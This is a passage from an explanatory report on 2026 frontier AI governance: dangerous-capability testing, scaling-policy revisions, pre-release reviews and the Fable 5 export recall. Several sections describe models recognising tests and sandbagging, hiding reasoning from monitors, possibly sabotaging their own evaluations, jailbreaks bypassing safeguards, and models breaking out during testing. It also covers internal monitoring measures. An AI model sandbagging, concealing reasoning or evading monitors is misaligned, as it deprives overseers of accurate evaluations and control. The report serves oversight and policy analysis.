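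METR has had the same trouble with its own tests, which failed to put an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities. METR said it would need harder tasks to set a limit from tests alone. It still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended task, focused on the wrong measures of success.

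Evaluators can write harder tests before they are needed, but harder tests usually involve longer tasks, which cost more to run and take longer to compare with human work. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), evaluators are already struggling with the speed of AI development and the rising cost of computing. Open-ended research is a promising source of difficult tasks because models still do it unevenly, but people have to mark the results, which brings back some of the subjectivity.

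### Models that recognise tests

A model can sometimes tell from its instructions or surroundings that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This makes tests of a model's tendencies less reliable, because the model may behave well during the test but not elsewhere. It affects tests of ability only if the model also deliberately performs below its best, which researchers call sandbagging. A successful hack still proves that the model can hack, but a failure is harder to interpret, because a model that is holding back gets the same score as one that lacks the skill.

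IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. That evidence is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in the institute's tests before release, recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when testers ask them to. Other methods cannot yet fully replace reading this reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

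In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down closely follows improvements in pretraining. If so, the models most likely to have new abilities will also tend to leave the most out of their written reasoning.

These findings concern how well people can monitor models, and don't prove that any model has hidden a dangerous ability during a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But it acknowledges that such capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

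Researchers can look inside the network for signs that a model recognizes a test, even when its written reasoning doesn't mention it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and also experimented with suppressing those signals. Developers can also compare test results with what the model does during monitored internal use. Fine-tuning a model on a task it appears to fail may help too, since training rewards it for doing as well as it can.

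IAPS recommends keeping models' reasoning readable. It also warns against relying too heavily on models to maintain their own tests, because a misaligned model could sabotage the results. Developers used both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the systems that evaluated them.

### The biology judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Several of these difficulties arose together in November 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted form, Fable 5.2. The company judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. For the previous version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had described that threshold as functionally replacing the rare expert talent that limits the development of new weapons, and had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not cross it.

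Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Participants had 16 hours for a research exercise on either rare earths or viruses that infect bacteria. Each exercise had 16 participants, and 13 in the virus exercise and 14 in the rare-earths exercise said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

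The estimated time saved rose by nearly 80%, while feasibility scores remained low. These low scores support Anthropic's conclusion, because a team that lacks rare expertise gains little from getting a bad plan quickly. The time saved matters more to a team whose experts can correct the model's mistakes.

Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's conclusion about automated AI research but agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the biology threshold, objecting only to the method behind that decision. Scores rise a little with each model, Anthropic decides that they are not yet high enough, and readers don't know what score would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz expected that one day a model would turn out to have made a step change, perhaps because somebody had found a way around its weaknesses, and was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

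The doubt is reasonable. Anthropic had published some numerical markers for Mythos Preview, such as the ratings that would count as evidence of CB-2, but it made the final decision by judging all the evidence together. The weaknesses that kept its models below the threshold were mostly failures of scientific judgement, and a skilled user or a better scaffold might suddenly compensate for them. Sixteen-hour exercises with a few dozen people might not reveal that anyone had found a way to do this.

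Tests that depend on people are also slow. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic relies heavily on such tests. For Mythos Preview, the company had to run its red-teaming and uplift trials on an earlier snapshot and use automated tests to argue that the finished model had similar abilities. If the automated tests measured a dangerous skill badly, a late improvement in that skill could go unnoticed.

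Missing evidence can also work in a developer's favour. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that with a single final threshold, any gap in the evidence counts towards concluding that the model has not crossed it. A developer with a weak test could then reach a more reassuring conclusion than one with a good test.

### What a sound negative finding must contain

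A developer that wants others to believe a model lacks a dangerous ability should therefore report more than a low score. It needs to include:

- The exact claim, including who would use the model, with what tools and for how long. "The model cannot help with biological weapons" is too vague to test.
- The version tested, whether it had safeguards, and how it differs from the version the developer will release.
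- The effort that went into elicitation, including prompts, tools, fine-tuning and cost, and whether results were still improving at the end.
- Evidence that someone with the ability would pass. In one trial, none of the biologists using Mythos Preview produced a plan without critical flaws, while experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. That makes the failures more informative.
- The number of attempts or participants, the results of a comparison group where people are involved, and the largest effect that the data cannot exclude. For 60 failed attempts, this is a success rate of about 5%.
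- Evidence that the test was still hard enough to tell strong models apart.
- Checks for cheating and sandbagging, and an account of how much the testers could see of the model's reasoning.
- The result that would have led to the opposite conclusion, written down before the test began.
- The changes that would make the finding out of date, such as further training or a much better scaffold.

Hong and colleagues come close to this standard. They registered their main measure in advance, compared two randomly assigned groups and reported the largest effect they could not rule out. Their result remains good evidence about novices using the models of mid-2025, but a developer releasing a model in late 2026 would need a new trial to make the same claim.

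## Capability thresholds, safety margins and the timing of tests

A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability holds only until the developer trains a better model. Companies therefore try to decide in advance what they will do when they can no longer show that a model lacks such an ability. They usually do this with an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, specified safeguards must be in place. These typically include filters against misuse and stronger protection for the model's weights. METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies.

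### How an if-then commitment works

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) grouped the company's safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All Anthropic's models had to meet ASL-2, which should stop most opportunistic thieves. If a model could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, it had to meet ASL-3. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, as well as theft by criminals, terrorists or corporate spies, but not theft by a state that specifically targeted the company.

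Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. If its evidence was too weak to show this, it had to add safeguards as though the model had crossed the threshold.

Under version 2.2, if safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic could use quick substitutes, such as blocking certain answers, switching to a weaker model for some subjects, or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic expected that the substitutes would usually be enough and that it would rarely need the harshest steps.

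The policy was weakest for the most dangerous abilities, because it specified little about what should happen if a model reached them. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details as models improved.

### How early a company has to act

Suppose a company measures a dangerous ability on an index and sets the capability threshold at 100 points. It can't wait for a model to score 100. A model may score just below the level at which the company acts, and its successors will keep improving until the next test. They will improve further while staff install the safeguards. After release, users will find better prompts and tools. The safety margin has to cover all of this:

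safety margin = r × (t + s) + g

The safety margin must cover the progress made between tests and while safeguards are being installed, plus any gains that people find after release. Suppose scores rise by 2 points a month, the company tests every 3 months, safeguards take 4 months to install, and people find a further 3 points after release. The margin is then 2 × (3 + 4) + 3 = 17 points, so if the threshold is 100, the company must act when a model scores 83. If progress doubles, the margin grows to 31 points and the company must act at 69.

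| Situation | Calculation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 × (3 + 4) + 3 | 17 |
| Progress doubles | 4 × (3 + 4) + 3 | 31 |
| Tests every month | 2 × (1 + 4) + 3 | 13 |
| Safeguards already built | 2 × (3 + 0) + 3 | 9 |
| Progress doubles, safeguards already built | 4 × (3 + 0) + 3 | 15 |

In this example, building the safeguards early helps more than testing three times as often, and is enough to offset a doubling of the rate of progress. But a 31-point margin equals almost eight months of progress at 4 points a month. During that time the company would pay for safeguards and turn away some honest users while its models were still below the threshold.

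The formula assumes steady progress, so the company has to widen the margin to allow for capability jumps. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend, which by itself would have used up nearly three quarters of a margin sized for seven months of steady progress. The index behind that trend measures general ability, and nobody has an equally well-tested index of the ability to make pathogens.

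Anthropic's first policy included a numerical margin, a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model that passed its tests and the threshold. How long the buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts nearly ten months. Tests every three months would leave almost seven months to install safeguards, and tests every six months would leave less than four. If progress were twice as fast, with ninefold growth every six months, the buffer would last less than five months.

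Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024, eighteen months before it announced Mythos Preview. In its public record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, because no available technique could predict it with confidence. The company thought the risk was minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it warned that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

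### Precursor capabilities

A developer that can't measure its distance from a threshold can look for precursor capabilities instead. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes these in *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) as "but for" skills, without which a model could not perform the dangerous action. It suggests ordering them from basic skills up to the unacceptable ability. A developer would report each one to a government AI institute as soon as it appeared, before release. Each could also trigger a modest safeguard, so that the company would not need one very large upgrade at the end.

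Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, had upper thresholds for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically speed up AI development. Both are hard to test for directly, so Anthropic watched for a simpler ability, completing a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model without this ability was below both thresholds. Once a model had it, Anthropic would begin testing for the thresholds themselves, and it aimed to be close to ASL-3 security by then.

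In the example with a 17-point margin, a precursor is useful only if models gain it at least 17 points before the threshold. For most dangerous abilities, nobody knows how far ahead the precursor appears. A large jump between two tests could carry a model past both the precursor and the threshold. A model that lacks the precursor can also be dangerous if an attacker already has that skill and needs the model only for the rest.

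A precursor capability gives no further warning once a model has it, and the developer must then judge whether the model has reached the threshold itself. By early 2026, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete half of tasks that take a person about 12 hours. That February, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the entry-level-researcher threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

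### Thresholds and retesting at three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability, including cybersecurity and the combined area of biology and chemistry. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", and its 2025 version also sets alert thresholds on early-warning tests. An alert should go off if a model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. Of the three approaches, this is the closest to the margin formula.

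| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | High and Critical levels in three areas | Critical capability levels |
| Margin | No number | No number, but in August 2026 OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the Critical level | Alert thresholds on early-warning tests |
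| Retesting | A report on overall risk every three to six months, with extra analyses for much riskier models | A review of its model reports at least every six months under EU rules | Periodic. The first version, in 2024, aimed for every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning |

The six-month review comes from OpenAI's separate framework for complying with the law, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. This requirement is looser than Google DeepMind's original schedule because a review of a report may involve no new tests.

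The biggest difference is in cybersecurity, where Anthropic has no threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, but the company removed the entry in February 2026. Mythos Preview's hacking skills therefore crossed no threshold in the policy two months later. OpenAI's next major model, Astra, did cross one in OpenAI's framework. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

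OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company was sure the model could, with suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra later that month. The rule did not stop the release, but it took effect while staff were still collecting evidence, and it covered work inside the company.

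### Anthropic's path to version 3.4

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised comprehensive tests every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, but still required tests after any fourfold increase in effective compute. Under the shorter schedule, staff had to test often when they needed time to improve the tests. The latest round had finished three days late, and some of the tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Testing less often to test better can be the right choice, but by the margin formula each extra month between tests requires the company to act earlier, and Anthropic dropped its numerical buffer in the same revision.

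Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic removed the effective-compute trigger and its public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That commitment had implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The policy now separates measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do from measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain at least its existing ASL-3 protections, but security strong enough to resist well-resourced state attackers is now only a recommendation.

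Two new Anthropic documents fill part of the gap. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals with dates, which Anthropic can change. Risk Reports, published every three to six months, must describe the threats, the evidence and the safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. They cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise applies when competitors are close and one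 with such a model lacks strong safeguards. The company says it might also pause in other circumstances but does not commit to doing so.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that better models were available by the end.
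- It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. With such uncertain evidence, and a political climate that favoured competitiveness, this mostly did not happen.
- One company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards. The research organisation RAND has described the highest of its security levels for model weights as "currently not possible".
- If careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

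The first reason fits the evidence on biology tests. The last reason depends on a prediction about rivals, which the company admits had not yet come true when it changed the policy.

### When progress has doubled

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more than once since February. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI has automated research.

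For the second route, Anthropic compares the pace of progress with the pace it would expect and with the fastest it has observed over at least three generations of models, without a significant contribution from AI. Progress must be at least twice as fast as both, meaning two years' progress in one. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase, and likely that progress would accelerate further on the same course.

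The rule therefore depends heavily on why progress has sped up. The slope ratio for Mythos Preview was high, but Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research. This kind of judgement can also raise the threshold. Suppose the baseline is 14 points a year, so the threshold is 28. If progress then runs at 25 points a year for three generations, and Anthropic decides that AI contributed little, 25 can become the new baseline and the threshold rises to 50. If Anthropic is wrong about the cause, the pace could almost double again before the company had to reconsider.

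In July, Anthropic decided that a model does not cross the threshold if AI only makes up for a slowdown in human-driven progress, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It reasons that such a trend may simply continue. But if the slowdown came from a temporary shortage of chips, progress could speed up as soon as the shortage ended, with research already highly automated. METR's October finding that AI might be doubling the pace at Anthropic would not establish whether a model had crossed the threshold, because the rule concerns the total rate of progress and its likely course as well as AI's share. Anthropic acknowledges that it has struggled to define the threshold and that earlier, more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

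### The dispute over the dropped pause

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), point out that Anthropic's original promise to pause was weaker than the binding commitment many people took it for, and that Anthropic did not correct them. The first policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

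Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite, partly because without the pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have credibly signaled to the public that the company thought the danger was serious, and a report that admits to high risk but defends deployment will not have the same effect. They became more positive after considering the alternatives, which were to pause and fall behind, or to keep the promise and use the exception. Using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do, though they worried that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing as much in return.

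They also wanted more firm commitments that would cost little and not depend on competitors, such as minimum spending on safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. They think Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz considers the lack of a gate before release the policy's most important omission, because no finding automatically stops a launch. The policy replaced fixed safeguards with a requirement for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would accept the same arrangement at every other developer. The old levels constrained the company, or at least forced it to admit when it broke a promise. Without that pressure, it may not even stay physically able to pause.

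Mowshowitz also noticed that reports every three to six months would lag behind models released about every two months. Anthropic must publish separate analyses for much more capable models, which partly solves this problem. A harder objection to answer is that the promises to delay don't cover the most likely case, a close race against a competitor with weaker safeguards.

The two analyses differ mainly on how much the old promise mattered. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, so they see little loss in practice. Events since February partly support each side. Anthropic has twice been more cautious than its policy required, with Mythos Preview in April and with a training delay in November, so discretion does not always lead to a faster release. But outsiders could not have predicted either decision from the policy, or cited the policy to object if the company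 had decided otherwise.

### Risks that begin before release

Most product safety rules apply when the product reaches the public. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* explains that this usually works because a faulty brake line is of little concern to the public until the car is on the road. A capable AI model is different because it can act while its developer is still building it.

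METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that even without a release, employees could misuse a model, the model could pursue goals its developer never intended, or somebody could steal its weights. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, forecast a model's abilities better before training it, and protect employees who report broken rules. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), adds that a model's weights still exist even if the company finds the model dangerous and decides never to release it. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model had already spread beyond the people meant to have them. CFG wants governments to define some systems as too risky to build and to demand guarantees before development begins.

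*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an article on LessWrong, reports that AI companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests. Judging from public documents, the companies seemed to leave much of this use unmonitored.

The gap between internal and public models has become substantial. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Staff were using both heavily for programming, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory models and had no plans to release it, so a rule that applied only at release would not cover it. In September Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported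 that OpenAI also had an unreleased model more capable than Astra, which produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding back a release can be a mistake unless the company also delays development and internal use. While customers wait, staff can keep using the model to build its successor, which widens the gap between the company's internal models and those available to the public. Outsiders also learn less about the model because fewer of them can try it. A longer delay is therefore not always safer, though this doesn't make Anthropic's decision to delay Mythos Preview wrong, because software makers used the time to fix flaws.

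Checks before internal deployment are still short. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview allowed time for automated tests and a search for obvious misbehaviour, but not for an uplift trial. Staff therefore started using the model widely before the company had its strongest evidence. A short first check is better than none, particularly if access is limited at first and expanded as results arrive.

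Version 3.4 also has a reporting rule for certain internal models. If Anthropic determines that one could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination, even if it began using the model earlier. The rule does not require Anthropic to stop using the model in the meantime. It mainly prevents the company from keeping a large increase in risk secret for months, provided that the company recognises the increase.

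Before training there is no model to test, so a check must cover forecasts and preparations. The company can record what it expects the model to do, finish its security work, and decide which results from snapshots taken during training would make it stop. A threshold based on loss could help, because developers can predict loss before a run much better than they can predict most abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan to use perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) alongside other tests. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI left the first threshold's exact value open. A dangerous skill can improve while average loss barely changes, so such a rule would still need tests of particular abilities.

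### After the July 2026 incident

The breach of Hugging Face's systems in July gave a concrete reason for earlier checks, because models caused the harm while they were still being tested. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped research-cluster runs of its frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume.

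Over the following weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested smaller models. In mid-August, OpenAI had yet to move many tasks to more secure systems. The new rules require stronger isolation for any program that runs code written by a model, and several barriers between risky work and the internet, so that a single failure does not connect that work to the internet.

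OpenAI already monitored internal coding agents and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools. Detectors now examine the network's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

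Much of this is s in the margin formula, the time needed to install safeguards. OpenAI had to do the work after the harm, while important research was stopped. The work might have cost less if the company had finished it before its models could break out, but it would have had to justify the expense with weaker evidence.

The incident and the Astra finding also led OpenAI to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, saying developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear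 power. OpenAI treats that as an aspiration, partly because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody can fully anticipate. By November, OpenAI was describing separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment (*Managing frontier AI risk*).

Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed that models had gained access to real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In August, OpenAI slowed down, but Anthropic said in a 186-page report that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there.

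### Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait

In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and the company said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

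*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, models a six-week training delay and estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. Small experiments can continue during the delay, and one company's delay does not stop its competitors, so delaying a single run need not hold up the field by nearly as much.

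On that estimate, the delay is a poor way to give the rest of society more time, and its value depends on what Anthropic finishes before January. If six weeks of work protects the weights from theft, or gives staff a reliable way to detect misbehaviour during training, the safeguards will be ready before the model instead of months after it. If the work falls behind schedule, the company will face the same decision again with more money committed to the run.

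As an experiment, Anthropic will wait two weeks before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, the use most likely to speed up the next model. The wait is 14 times as long as the review of Mythos Preview. Two weeks is enough for many automated tests and some expert red-teaming, but probably not for a large trial with human participants. Amodei wants a longer wait written into law. For now the wait is voluntary, and Anthropic can shorten or abandon it if a competitor pulls ahead.

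## Who reviews a model before release

Anthropic can abandon its two-week wait at any time, and most other checks developers make before a release are also voluntary. Someone is therefore more likely to act on a test result if people outside the company see it and can stop the release. During 2026 the US government examined several models before their release, mostly by agreement with the developers. It also forced one company to withdraw two models that customers were already using.

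### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed the order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide when a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks.

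The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, so the public may wait longer, though press reports often describe the 30 days as a review before public release. The government cannot use the order to block a model, because one clause prevents it from being read as authorising a mandatory licence, clearance or permit. An earlier version allowed 90 days for the voluntary review, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

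The benchmarks cover only hacking, so a sudden advance in biology would not by itself make a model a covered frontier model. But the order does address the slow pace of fixing software flaws, which limited the benefit of Project Glasswing. It told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm which are real and decide which to patch first.

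Anthropic had already worked with US agencies on pre-release tests for nearly two years. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine their models before public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

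Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

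On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

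Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security, a legal publication, notes that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Lutnick's letter as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

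The letter cited two legal grounds, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers raised several doubts about applying these rules to an AI model that people use over the internet:

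- Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if someone "releases" the technology. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, and never sees the weights or the source code.
- Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it.
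- The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals from everywhere.

Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because a rival can use a model's answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this argument weak. The export rules let companies share finished programs with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. By contrast, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

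A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Three days later Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations from the licence rule for Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, so the directive the customer had challenged was no longer in force. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

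In return, Anthropic reportedly agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. It also trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time.

It is less clear whether the technique was dangerous. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot properly compare the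 two accounts.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring each such bypass, or jailbreak, on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first, if Anthropic's tests are right. With a shared scale, the two sides could have debated the scores instead of the company's attitude. However, Anthropic and its partners are drafting the scale that regulators would use to judge them.

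The episode shows that a government can stop a model within days. It is weaker evidence for testing before release. US officials, AISI and private testers spent a total of thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A report from another company after the launch led to the recall. The order went further than the problem required, because it also cut off Mythos 5, which only selected defenders could use.

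### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its next release, GPT-5.6, on 26 June but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. OpenAI cited no legal order and described the arrangement as a request it had accepted. It released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

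The wait was useful in at least one way. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, AISI found universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of blocked hacking tasks, "within hours" of testing the model. OpenAI says it fixed them before the public release. AISI has no power to delay a launch, so OpenAI acted on the outside finding voluntarily.

Anthropic and OpenAI could reasonably have wondered what standard the government was applying. Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 when nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it, yet OpenAI kept serving GPT-5.6 to selected customers while fixing one. Timing explains part of the difference, since GPT-5.6 had not yet been released to the public. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public in April, before the order, even though AISI rated it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer's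 *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

CyberScoop reported that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls on Anthropic but called the approach "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". OpenAI also objected, saying in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

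### The unpublished August framework

The framework required by the June order was meant to make such decisions more regular. A White House official said it was complete by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented it to a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but decided not to publish it.

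Most public knowledge of its contents comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Their account, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in August, includes these terms:

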